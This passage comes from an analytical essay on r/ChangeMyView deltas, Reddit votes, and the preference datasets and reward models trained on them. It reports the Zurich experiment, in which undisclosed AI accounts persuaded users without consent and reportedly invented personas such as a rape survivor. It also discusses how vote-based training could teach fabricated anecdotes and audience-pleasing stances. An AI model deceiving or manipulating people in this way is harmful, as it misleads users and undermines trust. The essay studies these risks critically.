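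The raw percentages are also hard to follow. The paper gives the share of unsupported arguments in r/politics with both arrows visible as 11 per cent in one comparison and 5.8 per cent in another. The second comparison is with a subreddit that has no arrows, but r/politics is not on the paper's list of subreddits that switched directly from both arrows to none.

The larger problem for the question of dissent is that the study measured how people argued, not which side they took. A subreddit could become more factual while every comment in it supported the same conclusion. The civic style is ambiguous on this point because its strongest ingredient by far is language that stresses group membership, such as "we" and "our". More of this language might mean that members were working together on a common problem or affirming what they already agreed on.

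### The missing test: the same comment on either side

To show how much voters reward agreement, an experiment would have to randomise a comment's stance, keep its quality fixed and then count its votes. None of the experiments described here did all three.

*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) comes closest. In an experiment on Facebook, the researchers showed posts to roughly a million people and randomly chose which comments appeared underneath: none, two supportive ones, two opposing ones or one of each. This randomised the comments' stance in an ordinary feed, among people who didn't know they were taking part. But the researchers measured how people responded to the post and, in a companion survey, their attitudes. They didn't measure votes on the comments. They also used comments that real people had written, so supportive and opposing comments may have differed in wit, length or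 politeness as well as in stance.

Researchers could run a direct test with the paired comments suggested earlier, which are identical except for the side they take. In a pair about gun politics, both versions might cite one statistic, concede one point to the other side and end with a proposal, in the same tone and at the same length. A separate panel with equal numbers from each side would rate the writing, and the researchers would discard any pair in which one version seemed better. Members of a real subreddit would then read a thread containing one version, chosen at random, and vote as they normally do. Each person would see the comments in random order with the scores hidden, so that herding could not exaggerate the result.

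This could be done with volunteers in private communities like those in the 2025 Reddit experiment. Planting invented opinions in a public subreddit would deceive its members, and moderators might remove the comments before anybody voted. But volunteers who know that researchers are watching might vote more fairly than usual, so the test would probably give a low estimate.

In the earlier invented thread, switching a comment to the majority's side would raise its average vote by 0.12. If about 20 per cent of readers vote up and 5 per cent vote down, an experiment with 250 readers per version would usually be enough to detect that difference. If agreement were worth only a fiftieth of a vote instead of a tenth, the researchers would need about 6,200 readers per version. They would also need many pairs of comments on different topics, because the result from one pair might depend on its particular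 wording.

Even careful writers may fail to make both versions equally good, since the evidence on an issue is rarely balanced. Running the test in two subreddits with opposite majorities would deal with this, because any remaining difference in quality would cancel out, as in the simple model. The same design could show whether the lower scores Efstratiou found among r/ChangeMyView users come from what they believe or how they write. Researchers would only have to add a third version that takes the majority's side in the longer, less confident style those users tend to have.

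## r/ChangeMyView: votes by onlookers and deltas by the person persuaded

r/ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, lets the person on the receiving end of an argument reward a comment separately from the crowd. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster replies to it with a delta (Δ), while everybody else votes up or down as usual. Kal Turnbull, a Scottish musician, founded the subreddit in January 2013, at the age of 17, after noticing that all his friends held similar views. It had about 1.1 million visitors a week in March 2026.

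### The rules and what a delta means

*ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) reprints the subreddit's rules. Posters must hold the view themselves, explain their reasoning in at least 500 characters and be available to answer replies within three hours. A top-level comment must challenge at least one aspect of the view, "however minor", or ask a clarifying question. Replies further down the thread may agree with the poster.

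*What Gets Echoed?* (2019) quotes the rule that any user whose view has changed should award a delta, whether or not they wrote the post, and must explain what changed. A moderator commenting under Econlib's *change my view* (2015) said that nobody can award a delta to the original poster. A program called DeltaBot checks the deltas and, according to The Next Web (2019), keeps a leaderboard of the users who have earned the most.

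A delta therefore comes from somebody who says they thought differently before reading the comment, while an upvote can come from somebody who already agreed with it. If a poster defends the death penalty and most readers oppose it, those readers can upvote every reply without changing their minds. Elsewhere on Reddit, an upvote adds one point to a comment's score whether the comment persuaded the reader or the reader already agreed, and nobody can tell which.

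The rules call for a delta if a view has changed "in some way", so the change can be small. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) distinguishes full reversals, modifications of the original view, and concessions, where the poster accepts a good point without really changing position. All three earn the same symbol, and the paper does not report how common each is.

A discussion reprinted in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) shows how small a change of view can earn a delta. The poster argued that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should be paid more. One reply warned that unequal pay would cause resentment, and the poster awarded a delta for raising factors "that I previously ignored". Another suggested paying all teachers more and earned a delta when the poster agreed that everyone's pay should be high enough to prevent a shortage. The poster never said that the original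 proposal was wrong.

### Which arguments earn deltas

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) was the first large study of deltas and covered discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. Even in this forum, about 70 per cent of posters awarded no delta when their post had drawn at least ten replies from challengers and they had answered at least once. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. Early challengers also did better among people commenting in the subreddit for the first time, so the advantage wasn't just due to experienced debaters arriving sooner. After five rounds with the poster, a challenger had almost no chance of success.

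To study wording, the researchers compared arguments that made similar points. For each line of argument that earned a delta, they found an unsuccessful one under the same post whose opening reply was as similar as possible in vocabulary. They measured similarity by dividing the number of words that appeared in both replies by the number of distinct words across the two, leaving out very common words such as "the". They then trained a statistical model on 3,456 of these pairs and tested whether it could identify the successful argument in 807 new ones.

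Guessing which of two replies succeeded would be right half the time. A model that used the words of the opening reply was right 59.6 per cent of the time, and one that used only the overlap between the reply's vocabulary and the post's was right 65.1 per cent of the time. Successful replies used more content words that were missing from the post, but matched it more closely in function words such as "the" and "of". They were also longer, included more links and used calmer language. Length alone predicted the successful reply about 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers cut both replies to the same length, the overlap measures were still right about 64 per cent of the time.

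One reading is that people change their minds when they meet considerations they hadn't thought of, in which case deltas would reward new ideas rather than agreement. However, Tan and colleagues make no causal claims, and an accuracy of 65 per cent leaves most of the outcome unexplained. The outcome also depends partly on the poster. People who wrote "I" more often were more likely to award a delta, and those who wrote "we" were less likely, though predictions based on these clues were barely better than guessing.

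*The language of opinion change on social media* (Monti, Aiello and colleagues, 2022) examined 3.7 million comments on 46,046 social and political posts, using software to detect each comment's social purpose, such as sharing knowledge or expressing support. Comments that earned deltas had 119 per cent higher odds of conveying knowledge than other comments, and 80 per cent higher odds of pointing to something the two people had in common. Comments that expressed admiration or praise were less likely to earn a delta. The researchers suggest that these comments usually supported the poster's view, so there was nothing to change.

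Studies disagree about whether it helps to concede a point before making one's own. Musi and colleagues looked for sentences like "you're right about X, but Y" in the pairs Tan and colleagues collected. In three sets of comments labelled by hand, they found 262 such concessions in winning arguments and 314 in losing ones. The difference was statistically significant in only one set, where concessions were less common in winning arguments. Musi and colleagues suspect that concessions sound routine in a forum where everybody has to be charitable.

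Freeborn and colleagues used the same collection of debates and found the reverse. They had a language model label each reply for ten strategies, then used the labels to predict whether the poster would award a delta. Conceding and compromising was the best sign of success (coefficient +0.86), followed by building empathy (+0.39). Challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) and changing the subject (−0.48) were associated with failure. The coefficients don't translate directly into odds, because the statistical model also combined each strategy with a language model's forecast of the outcome.

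The difference may come from what each team counted. Musi and colleagues studied one construction with four conjunctions, while Freeborn and colleagues used a broader category that included offering compromises and finding common ground. The earlier study also compared arguments under the same post. Without that control, concessions could look effective because people make more of them when the poster is already friendly and open to persuasion.

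Musi and colleagues also ran their concession detector on Yahoo News comments that annotators had labelled as persuasive or not. It found concessions in 49.4 per cent of the persuasive comments and 33 per cent of the others. Concessions were more common in comments that outsiders considered persuasive, but not in the r/ChangeMyView comments that had changed somebody's mind. The comparison is loose because the comments came from two websites, the detector made many mistakes, and the Yahoo label also covered comments that merely tried to persuade. But it is a reason not to assume that onlookers can tell what will persuade somebody else.

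### How often deltas and votes coincide

Wei, Liu and Li (2016), in *Is This Post Persuasive?*, compared deltas with scores. They used 1,785 discussions from January 2014 to January 2015, each with more than 100 comments. Of the 2,056 comments with a delta, 78.7 per cent scored higher than the median comment in the same discussion. Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that the two measures are related and used scores as their measure of persuasiveness.

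However, about 42 per cent of all comments had a score of exactly 1, and another 15 per cent scored lower. The median comment in a typical discussion therefore probably had a score of 1, which a single upvote would beat. That upvote could have come from the poster, who had just said the comment was convincing. The figure also doesn't show how often the comment with the delta had the highest score, and none of the other studies described here reports this.

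Timing would also make scores and deltas correlate. Wei and colleagues found that earlier comments had higher scores, and Tan and colleagues found that earlier challengers earned more deltas. Timing predicted scores rather well when Wei and colleagues tried to identify the highest-scoring of the first ten comments. On a measure where a perfect ranking gets 1, random order got 0.26, posting order got 0.46, and their best model, which also used the text, the replies and the author's record, got 0.52.

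Votes and deltas can also influence each other. Upvotes move a comment up the page, where the poster may read it sooner, and voters can see when a comment has already earned a delta. Some of the overlap would therefore exist even if voters could not tell which arguments were convincing.

Na and DeDeo (2022), in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, compared deltas and scores across kinds of argument. Starting from words that express certainty or doubt, they used a program to group words and phrases that tend to occur together in r/ChangeMyView. They then looked for the six resulting patterns in 5.8 million replies. The table shows how comments dominated by each pattern differed from the average.

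| Dominant pattern | Chance of a delta (average 1.35%) | Score (average 2.84) |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and examples | 23.0% higher | +0.19 |
| Personal experience | 19.7% higher | +0.29 |
| Probability | 15.4% higher | −0.01 |
| Definitions | 18.5% lower | −0.14 |
| Relevance and assumptions | 19.4% lower | −0.10 |
| Deduction and certainty | 20.2% lower | −0.24 |

Voters and persuaded readers mostly favoured the same patterns. The exception was arguments from probability, which earned more deltas than average but no extra votes. Personal experience gained the most votes on r/ChangeMyView, as it did on LessWrong. The differences in score were proportionally smaller than those in deltas. The bonus for personal experience was about a tenth of the average score, while most differences in deltas were close to a fifth.

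These patterns describe how people argue, not which side they take, so the table can't show whether voters preferred their own side. If the data included the posters' own replies, some of the differences may also come from those. Posters defending a view often write things like "I never said that", which belongs to the relevance pattern, but they cannot receive deltas.

There is evidence on how political leanings relate to deltas, but not on how they relate to scores. Monti and colleagues inferred people's leanings from the partisan groups they took part in on Reddit. Commenters active in right-wing groups had 21 per cent lower odds of earning a delta, while activity in left-wing groups made no significant difference. When the poster and the commenter were both active in groups on the same side, the odds were about a third of what they otherwise were. The odds were 2.6 times as high for people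 on opposite sides as for people on the same side. People on the same side have less to change each other's minds about, and many of their comments were probably replies further down the thread that supported the poster.

Researchers could use deltas to test whether votes in r/ChangeMyView follow the audience's politics. They could find posts whose author awarded deltas to both a left-wing and a right-wing commenter, then compare the two comments' scores, adjusting for when each was posted. Because both comments persuaded the same reader, the comparison would roughly control for quality. If left-wing commenters consistently scored higher, the voters' politics would be a likely reason.

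People who change their minds in public don't seem to lose votes for it elsewhere. In *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (2022), r/ChangeMyView users who had reported a change of opinion averaged 9.6 points per comment in social and political subreddits, compared with 8.2 for those who had not. However, Efstratiou found that r/ChangeMyView users as a group score slightly lower than comparable members of their home communities.

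### Training pairs in which both comments disagree with the poster

r/ChangeMyView supplies 41,646 of the 385,563 preference pairs in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, or about 11 per cent. Only three of the other 17 subreddits supply more. The labels come from votes, and deltas play no part.

Suppose somebody posts that cities should stop offering free street parking. One reply argues that free parking helps town-centre shops compete with out-of-town malls. The poster hadn't thought of this and awards a delta, and the reply ends with a score of 12. An hour after the first reply, a second argues that parking charges fall hardest on low-paid night workers. The poster had already considered this and is unmoved, but many readers care about inequality and the reply ends with a score of 60. The dataset would record the second reply as preferred, while labels based on deltas would favour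 the first.

The dataset uses only top-level comments, so both comments in nearly every pair disagree with the asker. To see what a reward model can learn from such pairs, suppose its reward depends on two traits of a response: *d*, how much it disagrees with the asker, and *c*, how well it fits the onlookers' opinions.

$$r = \theta d + \varphi c$$

The weights θ and φ are what the model has to learn. Training uses only the difference between the winner's reward and the loser's:

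$$r_w - r_l = \theta(d_w - d_l) + \varphi(c_w - c_l)$$

If both replies oppose abolishing free parking equally strongly, *d_w* equals *d_l* and the first term disappears. The pair then provides no information about θ, which determines whether contradicting the asker is better than agreeing, but it does provide information about φ. If the reply that suits the onlookers keeps winning, training raises φ, and the model learns which kinds of contradiction onlookers like.

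An assistant can still learn from this material to contradict people. Developers often start by training an assistant to imitate good responses, and if they used the winning comments, almost every example would disagree with the user. Training on the preference pairs would then refine the style and content of the disagreement. If developers used only the pairs, the reward model's scores for answers that agree with the user would be unreliable, because the data from this subreddit contains hardly any such answers.

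In practice *d* varies somewhat, since one reply may dispute a detail and another the whole view. Which reply scores higher may depend on whether readers share the poster's opinion. Readers who reject it will prefer an attack on the whole view, but those who share it may prefer the reply that concedes the most, and the model would then learn to disagree less with the asker. The dataset includes only posts with a score of at least 10, so it may contain many opinions that readers liked. The post doesn't state whether readers share its opinion, but a model could learn which opinions are popular on Reddit and adjust its disagreement accordingly.

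Labelling pairs by deltas would bring the labels closer to the asker's own judgement but yield far fewer pairs. Tan and colleagues obtained 4,263 pairs from more than two and a half years of discussions, although their matching rules were strict. Deltas would also introduce their own bias. Because a delta marks a change in the asker's view, a response that confirmed a correct view could never win.

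### The University of Zurich experiment

Researchers from the University of Zurich gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on comments that had earned deltas, then used it to argue with r/ChangeMyView users who didn't know they were talking to a machine. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes the experiment, which ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The team randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of AI-written reply. Generic replies were based only on the post. Personalised replies also used another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from the model trained on comments with deltas.

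For every post, the system generated 16 candidate replies and had a language model choose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked each reply for harmful content. The system then posted it from an ordinary-looking account, usually about 15 minutes later.

| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% |
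| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on comments with deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users (top-level comments) | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The AI replies succeeded three to six times as often as human ones. The personalised replies did better than 99 per cent of individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. But the human average includes hasty one-line comments, while each AI reply was the best of 16 attempts. The team also commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the others were later deleted. If people who lost an argument were more or less likely than others to delete their posts, the success rates could be too high or too low.

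Tailoring replies to the poster's likely politics and background made no clear difference to how persuasive they were, as the intervals for personalised and generic replies overlap almost completely. Training on comments with deltas seems to have made the AI less persuasive, but the other two conditions also drew on models from Anthropic and Meta, which could account for some of the difference. The trained model may have been less persuasive because it learned to write like the subreddit's successful users, who persuade people less often than a general-purpose model does.

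The accounts also collected more than 10,000 karma, or between nine and ten points for each post they commented on, compared with an average of 2.84 points per comment in Na and DeDeo's data. Timing may explain part of the gap, since early top-level comments usually score well, but the replies could persuade posters without displeasing onlookers.

The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but neither the moderators nor the users had consented. Moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, filed a complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. The university gave the researchers a formal warning but initially said the findings deserved to be published. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and began legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish the paper,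 so only an extended abstract, written while the experiment was still running, remains public.

### OpenAI's persuasion test

OpenAI has also used r/ChangeMyView to measure persuasion, without posting anything there. According to its January 2025 system card for o3-mini, models wrote replies to posts from the subreddit, and human raters scored these replies and real ones for persuasiveness from 1 to 5. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles of the human replies.

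The test took its posts from a forum known for deltas, but its scores came from onlookers, who judged whether a reply seemed persuasive. Nobody had to change their mind. The Yahoo News comparison suggests that seeming persuasive and changing someone's mind can be different things. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, and said it would address it through its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour. A high score on such a test therefore no longer triggers safeguards under that framework.

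### Why persuasive comments can be wrong

A delta records that someone's view changed, whether or not the new view is more accurate. Someone who rightly believes a medicine is safe may award a delta for a frightening story about a side effect, and someone who wrongly believes it is dangerous may award one for a summary of the clinical trials. Every delta rate quoted above counts both as successes.

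Personal stories are a particular problem because readers can rarely check them. In Na and DeDeo's study, they were among the arguments most likely to earn a delta, and voters liked them best. According to the subreddit's moderators, the AI behind the Zurich accounts invented such stories, posing in different comments as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Training a system to win deltas or votes could lead it to do the same, since neither reward depends on the story being true.

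Votes are no more reliable than deltas as a guide to accuracy. Efstratiou cites interviews in which moderators of r/AskHistorians, a subreddit with strict standards for evidence, said that visitors tend to upvote answers that fit their biases, while more accurate answers get fewer votes. Stanford's description of its dataset also warns that the preferred response is not necessarily the more factual one. To find out how often people are persuaded away from the right answer, researchers could select r/ChangeMyView posts about questions with a known answer and count how many deltas marked a move towards it and how many a move away.

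## Reddit votes as training data: what the datasets hold and what models learn

r/ChangeMyView supplies about a tenth of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The other 17 subreddits cover subjects such as cooking, engineering, law and medicine, where one answer can be better than another whatever readers believe. Stanford researchers chose them partly for that reason, so a preference for agreement should be weaker in this dataset than on Reddit as a whole. Newer datasets include dozens of political subreddits and give a better idea of what models learn from votes on contentious questions.

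### How Stanford built its dataset

Each subreddit needed at least 100,000 subscribers, posts that ask a question or give an instruction, and members who value answers for being helpful. Answers also had to rest on something more objective than personal experience. r/AskScience met this condition, and Stanford contrasts it with r/AskAmericans. The list contains no subreddit devoted to party politics. Two subreddits about cooking and baking supply a quarter of the pairs, and r/AskEngineers supplies another sixth. r/AskSocialScience, where political opinions might matter more, supplies less than 1 per cent.

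Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts in a subreddit, so the researchers started with those and used Reddit's search to look for 25 similar posts for each. This gave them up to 7,500 posts per subreddit, and they took at most 50 comments from each post. They left out edited posts, posts that only linked to another page, and posts with a score below 10. They also left out comments by moderators, by the person who asked, and by people who had since deleted their accounts.

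From the remaining comments, they kept a pair only if the preferred comment was not posted before the other. The dataset's description gives this rule in two contradictory versions. In the introduction, the preferred comment is the later one. In the list of criteria, it is the one "written no later than" the other, which would select the comments that had longer to collect votes. The data fields show that the introduction is correct. One field gives the number of seconds by which the preferred comment followed the other, and its value is never negative.

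Stanford's sample entry fits this reading. Someone in r/AskCulinary asks how to break raspberries down to the seeds. The preferred comment suggests an enzyme and has a score of 340. The other comment, posted two seconds earlier, is about raspberry stains on a dress and does not answer the question, but it still has a score of 166.

### What the filters do to dissent

Both comments in a pair need a score of at least 2, meaning more upvotes than downvotes from other users. The dataset therefore excludes heavily downvoted comments. Even a dissenting comment that scores lower than the other comment in its pair must have had more upvotes than downvotes.

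In the invented car-free thread, the dataset would leave out the comment that agreed with the asker, because it ended at −12. The warning against buying a car, which ended at 140, and the balanced comparison of costs, which ended at 9, could form a pair if the warning appeared later. A reward model trained on that pair would learn to score the warning higher. It would learn nothing from the −12, although that score is the clearest sign of what the subreddit thinks about cars.

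Like removals by moderators, this filter can make voters look more tolerant than they are. Suppose five dissenting comments end with scores of −12, −3, 1, 4 and 9, and five agreeing ones with 3, 6, 8, 15 and 20. If we ignore timing, the agreeing comment scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, or 84 per cent. The minimum score removes three dissenting comments and no agreeing ones. The agreeing comment then scores higher in six of the ten remaining pairs, or 60 per cent.

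The filter makes sense because many comments with low scores are insults or spam, and Stanford wanted pairs in which one answer is more helpful, rather than less harmful, than the other. Because of the filter, a model trained on this dataset will probably pick up less of the voters' hostility to dissent than Reddit's full records contain. Starting from each subreddit's most popular posts may also bring in more votes from outsiders.

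### How well models predict the votes

The language model FLAN-T5-xl, trained on all 18 subreddits, picked the preferred comment in 72 to 73 per cent of new pairs. Accuracy in individual subreddits ranged from 65 to 80 per cent. Stanford also released two models trained on these pairs and on comparisons of chatbot responses collected by Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude. The model with 3 billion parameters scored 72.8 per cent, and the one with 780 million scored 72.0. This small difference suggests that much of the remaining error comes from votes that are hard to predict from the text.

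Training on fewer pairs can make a model more accurate. For r/AskCulinary, the researchers trained one model only on pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, using at most five pairs per post. This model was more accurate on new pairs with score ratios below 3.5, and no worse on the rest. Close results depend more on luck, so a model learns less from them about what voters like.

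Stanford warns that a model trained on one subreddit, such as r/AskCulinary, will predict poorly in an unrelated one, such as r/AskCarGuys, but gives no figure. If voters everywhere rewarded the same general qualities, such as clear writing, the model should do better, so much of what it learns must be local. Either local knowledge or local opinion would explain this. A model that can recognise a sound way to thicken a sauce may not recognise good advice about gearboxes, and voters in one subreddit may share a dislike of a particular car maker. Poor transfer alone cannot show which matters more.

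According to the dataset's description, herding may also have influenced the labels. A few early votes against a dissenting comment could decide the label of a pair, and the reward model would learn from that label as if it reflected the judgement of everyone who voted.

### Which traits win votes

A reward model gives a score without explaining it, so researchers have tried to identify the traits its predictions depend on. For example, in *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o propose traits by comparing comments. They kept the traits that best helped another language model reconstruct 1,000 winning comments from the Stanford dataset. GPT-4 then rated comments from 1 to 10 on each trait, and a simple statistical model predicted the winners from these ratings.

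The model was right 67.9 per cent of the time with 50 traits, 65.9 per cent with fourteen traits chosen by experts, and 61.9 per cent with five. If Stanford's 72 to 73 per cent is close to the best possible result, five traits account for about half of what a model can predict beyond chance. This comparison is rough because the test pairs may differ. Bravansky and colleagues suspect that the dataset is hard to generalise from, because their models' ratings diverged widely from those of a model trained on more varied data.

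In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) derived traits from the data instead of starting with readable ones. For each pair of comments, they converted both into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then broke each difference down into 32 possible traits, about four of which applied to a typical pair. A language model described each trait in words, and the researchers discarded descriptions that did not fit new pairs.

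The researchers took their Reddit pairs from *SHP-2*, Stanford NLP's larger successor to the first dataset. It has 3.97 million pairs and also covers the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They removed questions with an objectively correct answer, required the winner to have at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the loser, and took at most 1,000 pairs from each subreddit. Of the 25 traits with reliable descriptions, 12 predicted the votes after the researchers controlled for length. The table shows some of the larger effects.

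| Trait of the comment | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Concise, direct advice | +31 points |
| Long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote | +29 points |
| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 points |
| A definitive answer | +8 points |
| Informal language or slang | +7 points |
| A brief reply without substance | −12 points |

None of the 25 traits is a political stance. One trait, answering directly without redirecting the question or challenging its premise, comes close to agreement with the asker, but it changed the chance of winning by only about one point.

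However, the audit is poorly suited to detecting audience agreement because it pools all the subreddits. Suppose comments in favour of gun control win 60 per cent of the time in one subreddit and 40 per cent in another. Across both they win half the time, so the audit finds no effect, although voters in each subreddit prefer their own side. Only opinions that are popular across Reddit would show up. The traits also achieved only about 65 per cent of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so the reward model may use opinions that the list of traits does not include.

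Movva and colleagues also had a language model judge 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets on the same set of traits. Reddit voters favoured comments that were critical and emphasised harms and negative consequences, while people comparing chatbot responses for the Community Alignment dataset tended to reject such responses. The researchers describe the Reddit preference as "anti-sycophantic", but the trait covers criticism of anything. If someone complains about a landlord and a commenter attacks the landlord too, the comment is critical and still takes the asker's side. The preference is therefore consistent with the idea that onlookers enjoy seeing somebody contradict the asker, but doesn't prove it.

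### Adding the subreddit's name to the question

A model can avoid the pooling problem if its input names the community that voted. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, put the subreddit's name in front of each question and measured how much this helped. They reasoned that r/AskALiberal and r/Conservative might rank the same two answers about immigration in opposite orders, and that ordinary training would average the two rankings or follow whichever community supplied more data.

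They built a dataset for this purpose, ComPRed, with about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits. The subreddits are grouped by topic: 71 cover science, 63 politics, 37 gender and sexuality, 11 finance and 5 history. Subreddits in the same group differ in values or conventions. In the politics group, r/PoliticalDiscussion is the largest source, with 31,876 training pairs, while r/Conservative has 2,937.

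The rules resemble Stanford's, but the winner also needs at least twice the loser's score, and neither comment may have more than five times as many sentences as the other. Each thread supplies at most five pairs. Kumar and colleagues state no minimum score, but the two-to-one rule would exclude a comment at −12 if they applied it as a literal ratio, because 140 divided by −12 is negative. Downvoted dissent may therefore be missing here as well.

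They first trained pairs of reward models, one with the subreddit's name and one without, starting from Llama 2, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Group | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |

The name helped in every group, but never by more than 1.2 points. In politics, the 0.8-point gain is roughly 50 more correct predictions among more than 6,200 test pairs. If the two models disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of the pairs, chance would produce a gap that large about 5 to 16 per cent of the time. The history test had only 714 pairs, so its gain is about eight predictions and could easily be luck. The gender group has nearly three times as much training data as politics, and if its test set is proportionally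 larger, its gain is the most trustworthy of the five.

### Answers written for the right and the wrong subreddit

Kumar and colleagues then trained models to write answers. They first trained each model to imitate winning comments, then used direct preference optimisation to make it favour winners over losers. One version received the subreddit's name in both stages, and another never received it. To compare answers, they gave GPT-4 the subreddit's name, a question and two answers, and it chose the answer it predicted would get more upvotes there.

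Knowing the name made little difference to models that had only imitated winning comments. In politics, the judge preferred the version with the name 50.4 per cent of the time. It mattered more after training on pairs:

| Group | Right name preferred to no name | Right name preferred to a random other name |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| Finance | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| History | 62.3% | 56.2% |
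| Politics | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 54.0% |

The last column is the cleaner test because it compares answers from one model, given either the right or the wrong name. The version without a name is a separately trained model, which may be better or worse for other reasons. In politics, the answers with the wrong name fell almost nine points short of an even split. This is the largest difference in the column, as we would expect if votes in political subreddits depend more on who is voting.

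A wrong subreddit name hurt the model's results about as much as no name, or less. If the model had learned to take opposite sides in opposing subreddits, a wrong name should sometimes be much worse than none, because the answer would contradict its readers' views. But the researchers drew the wrong name at random from the same group of subreddits. The politics group includes r/ukpolitics, r/Israel, r/BasicIncome and several left-wing subreddits, so the new name would often belong to a subreddit with a similar audience or one interested in a different subject.

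For the human evaluation, the researchers recruited active Reddit users in Britain and the United States who resembled the members of eight subreddits. For example, people who judged answers for r/Conservative had to hold conservative beliefs, and those for r/AskWomen had to be women. About 58 per cent used the subreddit they were judging for at least occasionally, and the rest spent a few minutes reading it first. Each subreddit had about 30 questions, and three people predicted which answer in each pair would get more upvotes.

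They chose the answer written with the subreddit's name in 46.5 per cent of judgements and the one written without it in 37.1 per cent, and the rest were ties. The lead was wider for r/AskWomen (51.1 to 36.7 per cent) and widest for r/Conservative (50.6 to 27.6 per cent), while results in the history subreddits were mixed.

Some of the overall lead may come from basic competence, since at least one judge marked the answer as gibberish or repetitive in 14.2 per cent of cases with the name and 18.8 per cent without it. The result for r/Conservative rests on only 29 questions. Agreement among the judges was modest, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The judges were also predicting what a community would like, so a judge who believes that conservatives upvote conservative answers would pick those answers whether or not real voters upvote them.

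### Stance or style

Kumar and colleagues print four cases in which all the judges preferred the answer from the model given the subreddit's name. In one, from r/Conservative, someone asks for news sources that are right about 90 per cent of the time. The model not given the name recommends CNN, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian*, among others. The model given the name suggests *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News. The second list suits conservative readers, but the question is about accuracy, and the answer gives no evidence that its sources are more accurate.

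The r/AskALiberal question is whether racial profiling at airports is acceptable. Without the subreddit's name, the model's answer calls profiling pragmatic and then contradicts itself. With the name, the answer is written as if everyone agrees that the government should not search people because of their race. In both cases, the answer's position changes along with its wording.

In the other two cases, the answers differ more in style. Someone in r/AskWomen asks whether a man may look for a rich woman to support him. Without the subreddit's name, the model's answer is that this is gross and dehumanising. With the name, the answer is a joke about the different words people use for men and women who do it. In r/AskMen, adding the name changes the answer from a one-line saying to a few sentences of relationship advice. Kumar and colleagues describe the improvement mainly as one of tone.

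Four chosen examples cannot show how often the model changes sides, but the human results give a further hint. In those results, the name helped most for r/Conservative. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models tend to lean liberal. If so, r/Conservative is where the model's usual answer would disagree most with the audience. The result would fit a model that had learned what its audience agrees with, but a distinctive conservative tone could also explain it.

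Researchers could separate stance from tone by giving the trained model the same political questions under the names of two opposing subreddits, such as r/Conservative and r/AskALiberal. Readers who don't know which name the model received would mark which side each answer takes and rate its tone separately. If the answers change sides with the name, the model has learned stance. Some questions should have known answers, because a change in the model's account of the facts matters more than a change in emphasis. Others should be worded to reveal the asker's opinion. If a conservative asks a question in r/AskALiberal, an answer that follows the subreddit's view will contradict the asker.

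### Why the name adds so little

In politics, the subreddit's name brought an improvement of only 0.8 points, which looks small if voters reward agreement. One reason is that the subreddit is often clear from the question itself. If a post begins "As a libertarian, how do you...", the name is nearly redundant. Kumar and colleagues tested this explanation by training another model to guess the subreddit from the question, and found that the name helped more when the guess was poor.

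But the effect was weak. The regression coefficient was −0.0234 for each unit of log probability. If the logarithms are natural, going from certainty about the subreddit to a 1 per cent chance of guessing it would raise the odds that the model with the subreddit's name wins by about 11 per cent. A model that had won 55 per cent of the time would then win between 57 and 58 per cent. Predictable questions are therefore only a small part of the explanation.

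A second reason is that few pairs may involve opposing sides. In a partisan subreddit, most surviving answers probably agree with each other, because dissenters stay silent and moderators and the filters remove comments. Suppose that in only 4 per cent of pairs, one comment agrees with the subreddit and the other dissents. If the name raised accuracy on those pairs by 20 points and made no difference to the rest, overall accuracy would rise by 0.8 points, the same as in politics. A one-point gain on 80 per cent of all pairs would have the same result. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would have to label the stance of both comments and report accuracy on the opposing pairs alone.

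Much of the rest is probably noise. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports that even when people compare chatbot responses directly, without Reddit's timing and herding effects, predictions of their preferences level off at 66 per cent. It also reports that demographics explain only about 1 per cent of their judgements, though this may not apply to subreddits, which people choose partly for the opinions expressed there.

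The subreddit name also represents a whole community, including people who were outvoted. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge treating each subreddit as having a single set of preferences because Reddit doesn't publish individual votes. They warn that models trained this way could reinforce echo chambers by putting a community's norms ahead of dissenting views. In the simple model, an assistant would learn the same direction of preference from a subreddit where 60 per cent of voters share an opinion as from one where 95 per cent do.

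### Style and values in 680 subreddits

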